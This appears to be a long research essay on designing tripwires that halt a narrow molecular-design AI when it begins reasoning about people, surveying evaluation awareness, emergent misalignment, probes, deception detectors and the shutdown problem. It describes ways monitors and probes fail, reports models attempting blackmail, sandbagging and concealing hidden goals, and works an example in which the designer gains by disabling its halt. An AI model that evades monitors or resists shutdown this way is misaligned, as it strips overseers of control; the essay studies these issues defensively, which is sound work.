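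By day 4, the designer's internal state distinguishes records from different instruments and records from before and after a change of staff. The designer uses these differences only to correct readings. An alarm that triggers when the internal state contains such information goes off before the system has designed anything. It will go off again after every restart, because the differences are in the data.

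By day 41, the designer has received 60 orders and can draw conclusions that nobody gave it. If a pump fails at high voltage, the designer expects the next order to be for a sturdier one. It would also predict the right order after kinds of failure that have never occurred. An alarm triggered by this kind of reasoning stops the system here, before the reasoning has changed a design.

On day 55, the designer ranks the worse of two pumps higher because that pump will bring a follow-up order. An alarm set to detect planning first goes off at this point, as it did in the original version of the example. The designer still falls well short of Carlsmith's standard, since its model of the customer is crude and it may have no concept of governments or off-switches. But it has begun to choose its output for an effect outside chemistry, on the customer, and the same procedure would be dangerous with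 a better model of that customer.

The dates are invented, and the gaps might be much shorter in a real system. If all three conditions were first met in the same training step, it would hardly matter which one the tripwire tested.

### Predicting the instrument by way of its user

Carlsmith gives three reasons why developers might end up with strategically aware systems: they are useful, the most efficient training methods may produce them, and awareness may appear as a by-product of sophistication. He puts most weight on usefulness. A laboratory that wants a limited AI has already chosen to forgo that benefit, so its main concern is awareness appearing as a by-product.

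A system that receives one kind of information may infer another as a by-product of prediction, in ways its developers did not foresee. Suppose the designer is trained to predict chemical measurements from a single instrument, and its predictions are still slightly wrong. The readings drift upwards after each calibration, so it can improve its predictions by tracking the time since the last one. Calibrations come at irregular intervals, so it can improve a little more by predicting the next. They tend to be late when many samples are waiting, because the technician postpones them when she is busy. If the designer represents something that gets busy and postpones work, it has the beginnings of a model of a person. Training favours each step towards that model because each step reduces the error in the designer's predictions.

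However, each step improves the predictions less than the one before. A rule that long queues delay calibration would predict the readings almost as well as a model of the technician's priorities, and a network of limited size would gain more accuracy by using its capacity for something else. A system trained to predict is therefore more likely to learn information about people than to learn to reason about them.

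Nobody seems to have tested this on chemistry data. The nearest evidence comes from language models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared models' internal states when they processed messages from real users and questions from published tests. In two Olmo models, these states already differed after the first stage of training, which only teaches a model to predict text. Further training on example conversations made the difference clearer. So a predictor can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. But people wrote all of the training text, and some of it probably discusses tests, so it encourages a model to learn the distinction far more than a molecular designer's training data would.

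### Means that lie outside chemistry

Planning is a search for actions that lead to a goal, and nothing in the search itself limits it to chemistry. The designer finds better pumps when it runs longer simulations, so more computing time helps it reach its goal. Engineers might even let it divide its own computing time between tasks, which Carlsmith's definition of planning would cover. The next steps toward strategic awareness are to notice that a scheduling program allocates the time, that the program responds to orders, and that people give those orders.

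How far the search goes depends on the system's objective. If the laboratory scores each order separately and starts a fresh copy for the next, the designer gains nothing from still running next week. If the objective is the total quality of everything it ever designs, making today's pump slightly worse is worthwhile when that brings in a follow-up order. Arbital adds another route, in which a system that specialises in self-improvement becomes good enough at it to give itself the generality to learn everything else.

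Strategic awareness can also arise from several narrow systems working together. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive with several narrow programs. One predicts the long-term earnings from a plan, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks. None of them is trying to maximise earnings, but together they plan strategically. If the laboratory linked its designer to a scheduler and a program that drafts orders, a tripwire that monitored only the designer might detect only chemistry and miss the planning done by the combined system.

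Carlsmith warns, however, that people have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. Driving might have seemed to require broad understanding, yet the self-driving cars he considered had little of it. Superhuman chemistry may also require less than expected, which would be good news for limited AI. The argument from search shows that a wider range of means would help a planner, but it doesn't show that chemistry requires them.

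### When training on one skill changes others

The third route has the most experimental evidence, although the evidence is about behaviour and only indirectly about awareness. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on subjects the dataset didn't cover. In the best-known example, models fine-tuned on insecure computer code became broadly misaligned.

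*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* extends this finding. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. If a laboratory trained its system on molecular data generated by another AI, the system might therefore acquire that AI's faults, even if the data contained no words.

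The size of the effect varies widely. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in such research, reports a test with eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' 2025 work. The team fine-tuned models on two harmless datasets, one of aesthetic preferences and the other of scatological ones, and collected 150 answers to each question. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The models gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%) after training on the aesthetic dataset, and 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the scatological one. Explicitly misaligned code had produced a rate of 4.0% in another team's experiment.

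*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports much higher rates, based on 168 questions with eight answers each. The rate was 26.8% for a model fine-tuned on medical material, 34.5% for one fine-tuned on finance and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on sports. The starting model also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides misalignment into eight behaviours and measures each before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B already scored as misaligned in 70% of cases on the deception measure, so fine-tuning had little room to make it worse.

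*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal state on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the internal state in similar directions on training and test questions. This suggests that narrow training changes something the model already uses across many subjects.

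These rates don't measure awareness. The models had already learned about people, computers and AI from ordinary text, and the fine-tuning changed how they behaved but may not have taught them anything about their situation. A network trained only on molecules has no general way of dealing with people that more chemistry training could corrupt. The finding matters more if a laboratory, as a shortcut, fine-tunes a general language model to design molecules. That model would already know a lot about people, and the chemistry training might change how it used that knowledge in ways that no chemistry test would reveal.

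*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that models that had picked up habits such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions could describe those habits without being trained to. Narrow training can apparently teach a system a fact about itself if it already has the relevant concepts.

### What current models know about their situation

Current tests measure only one part of strategic awareness, called situational awareness. This is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether people are training, testing or using it. The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 divides it into seven components. Much of the newer work focuses on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evaluation awareness as a key development of the past year.

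In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. After each transcript they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether somebody needed the answer or only wanted to see what the model would do. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.80 and 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

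These scores partly reflect style. Six models each judged transcripts of ordinary use produced by all six, and every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like. The scores also depended on the question asked, because a question that worked well on one model could be almost useless on another. Li and colleagues distinguish the capability they measured from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested. They treat their scores as an upper bound on that tendency, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

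Unprompted remarks about testing have become more common during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so the levels are not comparable between the two reports. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

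Open models' answers mention being tested much less often. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to honesty-test questions from each of six models, and another model graded them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and at most 0.2% scored 3. Yet in all six models, the internal state distinguished test questions from ordinary messages better than chance. How strongly it did so on a given question was a poor predictor of whether the answer mentioned a test.

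A single measure of awareness can therefore mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures across 37 open models and finds that most of them do not correlate with one another. Much of what looks like test detection is sensitivity to the format of benchmark questions. A tripwire calibrated on one measure could miss a system that had become aware in another way.

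*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured awareness and behaviour in 13 large models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, but only 0.18 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and 0.21 for sabotaging the mechanisms meant to control them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness but little harmful behaviour, while Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to it.

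This gap looks like the one between reasoning and planning in the molecular designer. It is encouraging because it means a system can know a good deal about its position without exploiting it. But Huang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may account for much of the restraint. A limited AI would not have been trained in how to treat people it was never supposed to know about, so the low scores for conduct may not carry over to it.

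### Where to set the threshold

In 2024, Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing a tripwire in the policy sense. A capability should (a) be connected to a plausible threat, (b) require safeguards that are hard to put in place, (c) have very high damage potential without those safeguards, (d) be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests, and (e) be likely to emerge fairly soon. Strategic awareness does well on (a) and (b). The case for (c) rests on argument, and language models already have enough situational awareness to make (e) plausible for any system built from one. Strategic awareness is weakest on (d), because researchers do not agree on what to measure. Karnofsky listed general skills such as planning and evading oversight only as further possibilities, outside his six main tripwires.

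To make (d) practical, he introduced "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that somebody could run. If a model passes one, developers should assume that it may have the capability. They can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure a skill the limit eval requires. If a model fails one of these, that is evidence that it would also fail the limit eval.

A limit eval might give the molecular designer a series of orders in which slightly worse pumps reliably bring more work, to see whether its rankings change. A simpler test would check whether it can predict the next order from the previous ones. If it can't, it is unlikely to be planning around its customers. Unlike a test of chemical knowledge, both tests show the system that its customers respond to what it delivers, so the laboratory should run them on a copy and then delete the copy. Failure is reassuring only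 if the designer has no reason to fail on purpose, and the tests are partly meant to find out whether it has one.

The companies have since replaced the frameworks that Karnofsky discussed. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's second version from April 2025, Google DeepMind's third from September 2025 and Anthropic's version 3.1 from April 2026. These are still policies for companies, which can set a threshold at the point where a model becomes dangerous and prepare safeguards in advance. An automatic halt has to come earlier, before the system can resist it. Carlsmith's criterion, that a system can answer strategic questions about as well as a person, is therefore too late for a tripwire. A better outer limit is the point where a system understands the two facts in Yudkowsky's off-switch example, because it could understand both while knowing very little else.

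Huang and colleagues instead combine many signs into one score. They multiply a model's scores for misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, so a low value on any one lowers the total. A model with 0.5 on each would get 0.125, and the actual totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Across the 13 models, the score correlated strongly (0.84) with how often they failed in simulated loss-of-control scenarios. That correlation probably overstates how well the method works, because the team built the scenarios from the same components as the score.

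A combined score would be a poor tripwire for a limited AI, though it makes sense for comparing general models. Situational awareness is one of five components of the evasion factor. If the five count equally, a jump in the AI's situational awareness from 0 to 0.7 would raise that factor by only 0.14, and the total by less, even though the laboratory would want to halt the system on that jump alone.

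For a designer trained only on molecular data, reasoning looks like the best place for the threshold. An alarm set on information would go off constantly, and one set on planning would leave developers only the time between the system's first plan and its first effective one. Halting at reasoning will sometimes stop a system that would never have misused what it knew, but a laboratory with a single task to finish can probably tolerate a few such interruptions. A designer made from a general language model would trigger the same alarm on its first day, so its developers would have to wait for signs of planning, even though the system would already know a great deal about them.

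## Detecting the change from inside the system

An alarm that goes off when a system begins to reason about people must detect that reasoning in a running program. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) distinguishes semantic tripwires, which attempt this, from technical tripwires, which don't. A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire reacts to events that developers can check without understanding the algorithm, such as changed code or a forbidden connection.

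Technical tripwires are much easier to build. Every minute, the laboratory with the molecular designer could compute a checksum, a short number that depends on all the designer's parameters, and halt the system if the number changed. It could also halt the system at any attempt to connect to a network. False alarms should be rare, because no chemistry order requires changing the parameters or connecting to a network. But the designer could also rank a worse pump higher to bring in a follow-up order without doing either, and neither tripwire would detect this.

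Babcock and colleagues compare a semantic tripwire to an assert statement, a line of code that checks a condition and stops the program if it is false. A chemistry program might assert that the charges in a molecule add up to the right total, and the designer's tripwire would assert that no model of a person had influenced the ranking of two pumps. An ordinary assert statement is part of the program it checks and can be read by it, but Babcock and colleagues would keep the details of a semantic tripwire out of the AI's readable memory, because a system aware of a detector may come to avoid it.

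A 2017 paper on AI containment argued that it was too early to design the contents of semantic tripwires, since nobody knew which algorithms an advanced AI would use. It advised researchers to work on technical tripwires and on where to place the checks. It also explained that when containment has several layers, an alarm can trigger a shutdown even if an AI's attempt to break through a layer fails. Without an alarm, an AI that gets through one layer can keep its progress and work on the next layer later.

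The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggested two variants in a 2022 comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. "Tripwire artifacts" are things in the system's environment that are unrelated to its task. The system doesn't know which things these are and is penalized heavily for disturbing them. "External watchdogs" are smaller, faster systems that react when the main system behaves in an unfamiliar way. Both variants come from a list that Kulveit wrote in about 40 minutes and that includes no designs.

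Kulveit describes artifacts that discourage bad behaviour through the reward, but a laboratory could also halt the system when it touches one. For the molecular designer, the artifacts might be a few files that no order refers to. A watchdog might track the designer's usual pattern of memory use and react within milliseconds, long before a slower monitor had finished its analysis. But it would also raise false alarms, such as at the first order for an unfamiliar kind of molecule, because it detects unusual activity, most of which is harmless.

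### How a linear probe works

Researchers have several ways to look for particular content in a trained neural network, of which a linear probe takes the least compute. A language model passes each token through a series of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use and change. A probe is a list of the same length that defines a direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, which measures how far the activation points in that direction.

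*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes how to build a probe that separates tests from ordinary use, in this case for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers collected contrasting examples, such as a question asking whether the model knew it was undergoing an evaluation, answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. They averaged the activations for each kind of example, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave the direction v. For a new text with n tokens and activations h₁ to hₙ, the score is

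s = (v · h₁ + v · h₂ + … + v · hₙ) / n

and the probe flags the text if s passes a threshold.

Many other probes use logistic regression to compute p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)), which runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on examples that people labelled positive and low on the rest. For an example with label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative), training minimises the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. In both cases, the probe learns only from the labels.

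The team trained 480 probes on Llama, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. It tested them on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset and kept the best probe trained on each dataset. These six scored an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.83. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe the team chose for further work reached 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

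AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a tripwire has to stop the system at a particular score. This team's paper and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) both use the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of positives caught minus the false alarm rate. This is a poor rule for rare events. Suppose a loose threshold catches 80% of positives with a 10% false alarm rate, and a strict one catches 65% with a 0.1% false alarm rate. J is 0.70 for the loose threshold and 0.649 for the strict one, so maximising J selects the loose threshold even though it produces a hundred times as many false alarms.

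Developers can instead fix the false alarm rate first. They score a large sample of harmless cases and set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile, so that 1% of the sample would trigger the alarm. Then they measure how many of the cases the alarm should catch score above the threshold. The result depends on setting the threshold correctly. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

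### When a probe learns the wrong thing

A probe can use any feature that correlates with its labels. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, labeling benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as ordinary use. It classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat messages. She then had another model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without suggesting that they were part of a test. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

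When Devbunova trained a new probe on both formats in both contexts, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. Better training data can therefore fix the problem, at least when researchers have already identified the confounding feature. Heidari and colleagues similarly built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that matched in style, length and topic and differed only in their wording about testing or ordinary use.

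The molecular designer would pose the same difficulty. If its developers trained a probe on customers' orders as positive examples and randomly generated problems as negative ones, the probe might learn to recognise the layout of an order form. It would then score well in testing and go off at every order.

A model may also encode a concept along more than one direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments for wrong answers from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The team then repeatedly removed the direction it had found and searched for another. It found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter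 one. A tripwire that monitors only one of these directions might miss deception encoded along the others.

### Detecting deception

Nobody seems to have built a probe that detects when a chemistry system first forms a model of a customer. The closest work is on deception, which Babcock and colleagues give as an example of what a semantic tripwire should catch.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared four lie detectors. Two were probes, one used the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers, and one was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. When the team prompted 31 open models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The team also trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One set of these models, for example, treated every user as a woman. When a user asked for a French translation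 of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, such a model used feminine word endings but claimed to have no information about the user's gender.

On these trained models, the probes and the probability-based detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.65, down from 0.81–0.85 for prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The trained models are the more relevant test for a tripwire, which must detect something that training produced.

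Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results from larger probes and more data. They trained the probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the text. To score a model's answer, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". They tested this on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight.

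The highest value came from a model trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of these denials. When the system prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally and still denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in this context. If so, the probe is right not to flag the denials, but a laboratory that tested only with free-tier prompts would learn nothing about what the model does in other contexts.

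Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on AI agents doing an ordinary task, some of which were also told to pursue a hidden side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false alarm rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. However, they set the thresholds on the same data they used for the results, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

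A probe can also fail by ranking examples backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.376, which is below chance, for probes on four models after reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that in honest training examples, what a model represents as true always matches the answer it is about to output. A probe trained only on these examples can learn to detect the upcoming answer instead of what the model represents as true, and it then scores a lie as true. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.0 in cases where probes trained only on honest ones scored near zero. A laboratory whose designer has always behaved well has only honest examples to train on, so its probes could fail in this way.

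### Monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text for signs of danger. It needs no access to the activations and no probe training, and it can quote the sentence that triggered the alarm. Engineers can then check the alarm by reading that sentence, whereas a probe gives them only a number.

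The monitor that read written reasoning was the most accurate of Cooney and colleagues' four detectors on trained lying, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the test favoured this monitor because the team, to make sure that their models were really lying, had used models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Heidari and colleagues found that open models rarely mention being tested, even when their activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that developers have several times accidentally put pressure on written reasoning during training, and that models can do more and more without it. They also found that monitors run through AI companies' online services performed worse than the best open models, because the services blocked many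 of the requests. A tripwire that depends on another company's model could therefore fail on the material it is meant to inspect.

The molecular designer outputs atoms and coordinates, so it has no written reasoning to monitor. Its developers could teach it to explain itself in English, but they would have to train it on human language, which contains a great deal of information about people.

### Reading what a model does not say

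Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to turn activations into words. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an activation at some layer would affect the model's final-layer activations, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. Averaging removes what is peculiar to one text and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say certain things. For an activation h, the lens computes

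word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is inclined to output, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens's list included "leverage" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read the shutdown notice. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" had appeared early on, before the model had written anything. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and it wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of them. The directions for words like "fake" affected this behaviour.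 When the researchers removed them from the model's activations, the share of runs in which it called the scenario a test fell to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

The team also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared as the model began its answer, while an unaltered model showed almost none. Another had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used to train it and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23.

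This method may suit a tripwire for reasoning, because it tends to find information the model is reasoning with and to miss information it uses automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. By analogy, a designer that worked out what a customer would do next might trigger the alarm, but one that automatically corrected for an instrument's bias would not.

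Gurnee and colleagues note that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through these representations. The basic lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, and a word alone doesn't show what it refers to. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud" because the model had recognised the deception. Similar words appeared in the model that cheated on coding tasks, apparently describing its own intentions. A tripwire that reacted to "fake" would therefore halt both models.

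For the molecular designer, the larger problem is that its vocabulary consists of atoms and coordinates. The lens would return a list of atoms, none of which means "customer". Developers could use all three methods on a system made from a language model, but such a system would contain information about people from the start. For a system trained only on molecules, they would have to rely mostly on probes and technical tripwires.

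### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the designer takes one million reasoning steps a day, and the monitor checks each one with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On a day when one step contains the event the tripwire is meant to catch, the other 999,999 steps produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor is certain to catch the event, the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 1 in 1,000.

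If every alarm halts the system, the designer runs for an average of 86 seconds between halts. Even if an engineer could clear each alarm in ten minutes, the designer would be switched off 87% of the time. The 1% and 2% false alarm rates in the studies above would produce 10,000 and 20,000 alarms a day. Babcock and colleagues were concerned that developers would ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false positives, and at these rates developers would almost have to do so to keep the designer running.

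To get only one false alarm a month, the laboratory would need a false alarm rate of about one in 30 million steps. Showing that a monitor had achieved this would also be hard. If a monitor makes no mistakes on n independent harmless cases, its false alarm rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The laboratory would therefore need 90 million harmless steps without an alarm, or three months of the designer's work. A perfect result on 40 prompts, the number Gurnee and colleagues used for the coding test, would show only that the rate is below 7.5%.

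The calculation treats the true event as a single step, but a designer that has formed a model of its customers will probably use it more than once. The laboratory could divide the steps into blocks of 100 and halt the system only if at least five steps in a block raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent, they would halt the system about once in four years. If the designer used its model of customers at every step, a monitor that caught only 20% of those steps would still almost certainly halt the system within one block. In practice, though, false alarms cluster: Devbunova's probe failed on nearly every message in an unfamiliar format, and an order in a new layout could similarly push hundreds of consecutive steps over the threshold.

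A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose the first check catches 90% of true events with a 0.1% false alarm rate, the second catches 90% with a 1% rate, and their errors are independent.

| When the system halts | False alarms per day | True events caught |
|---|---|---|
| First check fires | 1,000 | 90% |
| Second check fires | 10,000 | 90% |
| Both fire | 10 | 81% |
| Either fires | 10,990 | 99% |

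If the two checks err independently, requiring both to fire before the system halts cuts the false alarms from 1,000 a day to 10, because the second check fires on only 1% of the harmless steps that set off the first. But if an unusual order form tends to set off both checks, the second might fire on 30% of those steps, which would leave 300 false alarms a day. Correlation also weakens the opposite arrangement, in which either check can halt the system. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of true events together miss 1%, but if they miss the same events, they still miss 10%.

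Babcock and colleagues recommend combining containment methods from different categories, because methods within a category tend to share strengths and limitations. The same applies to detectors. Two probes trained on the same examples inherit the same labeling errors, even if they read different directions. A network alarm has little in common with a probe, but it can't confirm that the designer is modeling a customer if the designer hasn't tried to connect to anything. A more useful second check might repeat the order on a copy of the designer, with the suspected model of the customer removed from its activations, and see whether the ranking of the pumps changes. That would test whether the designer used the model, whereas the probe detects only its presence. The two checks would still share some errors, because the probe would determine what to remove.

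### The shortage of true examples

A laboratory can estimate a tripwire's false alarm rate from ordinary work, as long as that work is harmless. Measuring how often the tripwire catches a limited AI becoming strategically aware would require verified examples of that happening, and nobody has one.

Research on deception has a similar gap. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as either strategic deception or honest behaviour. Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player does this by bluffing to influence what the other players conclude, whereas an opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice would probably be more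 like the opossum. A detector that worked perfectly on strategic deception might therefore correctly ignore this model, and a detector tuned to catch the model might miss strategic deception.

Two other problems affect the labels. A model that lies because a prompt tells it to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and a prompt that appears to make a model lie may instead have changed what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, which they think may help but are probably not enough on their own. One, which Hollinsworth and colleagues later used, is to detect statements the model represents as false, regardless of intent.

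Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained for this kind of research and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They also point out that researchers need some way of detecting a lie before they can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, so they can only build test cases in which the lie is already detectable.

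When labels are uncertain, it is hard to tell whether the detector failed or the example was mislabelled. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models was trained to do badly at mathematics and deny it, and the probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model's denials. When they showed the model an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They concluded that the model may not have represented the goal as its own until it saw the example. This is plausible, but the probe's result can't confirm it without an independent way to establish what the model represented.

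The models may also represent the available examples as artificial. The evaluation-awareness probe on Llama classified 100% of the prompts in one deception dataset as tests, and 94%, 81% and 37% in three others. Given Devbunova's results, some of these classifications may reflect the prompts' layout. But if the models do represent the scenes as staged, a detector developed on them is based only on deception in situations the models represented as tests.

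The laboratory could try to make its own example by training a copy of the designer to prefer worse pumps when they bring in more orders. But the copy might only learn to rank a certain kind of pump first, as a model might learn to react to the name Alice. To find out, the engineers would have to change how the customers respond, for instance by sending follow-up orders only after good pumps, and see whether the rankings changed without further training. If the rankings changed, the engineers would have one example of roughly the right kind to train a probe on. However, a model of customers that arose as a by-product of chemistry might look different inside the network from one produced by deliberate training.

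## Why a system might resist being halted

A tripwire needs a halt that works as well as an alarm that goes off. For a simple game-playing program, the halt is trivial. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that almost certainly doesn't know people can switch it off and has no means of stopping them. Whether it shuts down depends only on its operators. If a system knows about the halt and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on the system's goals. (Thornley adds that readers who object to talk of machines knowing or wanting things can take it to mean that they act as if they did.)

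The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the instruction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied it with a shutdown button, which they saw as the crudest form of correction. They wanted a model simple enough to calculate with and didn't expect engineers to fit such buttons to real systems. None of the fixes they tried met all their requirements.

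### What a halt costs the designer

Suppose the molecular designer has worked out that a monitoring program can stop it. Its objective is the total quality of everything it delivers. The designs it has already delivered give it a score of 20, and finishing its current project would bring that to 100. If the tripwire halts it first, the score stays at 20. It estimates a 10% chance of being halted, and it can disable the halt by using computing time worth 1 point.

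If the designer leaves the halt alone, it has a 90% chance of scoring 100 and a 10% chance of being halted and scoring 20, so its expected score is 92. If it disables the halt, it loses 1 point and scores 99. Disabling the halt gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of a halt is above 1.25%. At 10%, this would be true for any penalty below 8 points.

The calculation doesn't include a wish to survive, and its result would be the same if the objective were making crystals or proving theorems. This is instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". Scoring each order separately would make the numbers smaller, but the designer would still lose a pump if halted halfway through it.

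Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. An agent may have several goals, including respecting what people want. Staying on could then help with one goal and damage another, so we can't conclude that the agent would resist a halt without knowing what its goals are and how it weighs them. The argument needs further assumptions to show that agents would resist a halt when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also frustrate many goals.

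This is a reasonable objection to general claims about AI. It applies less to a limited AI, because developers who keep a system from learning about people can hardly give it the goal of respecting people's wishes. The designer's objective covers only chemistry, and the simple calculation works best for that sort of objective.

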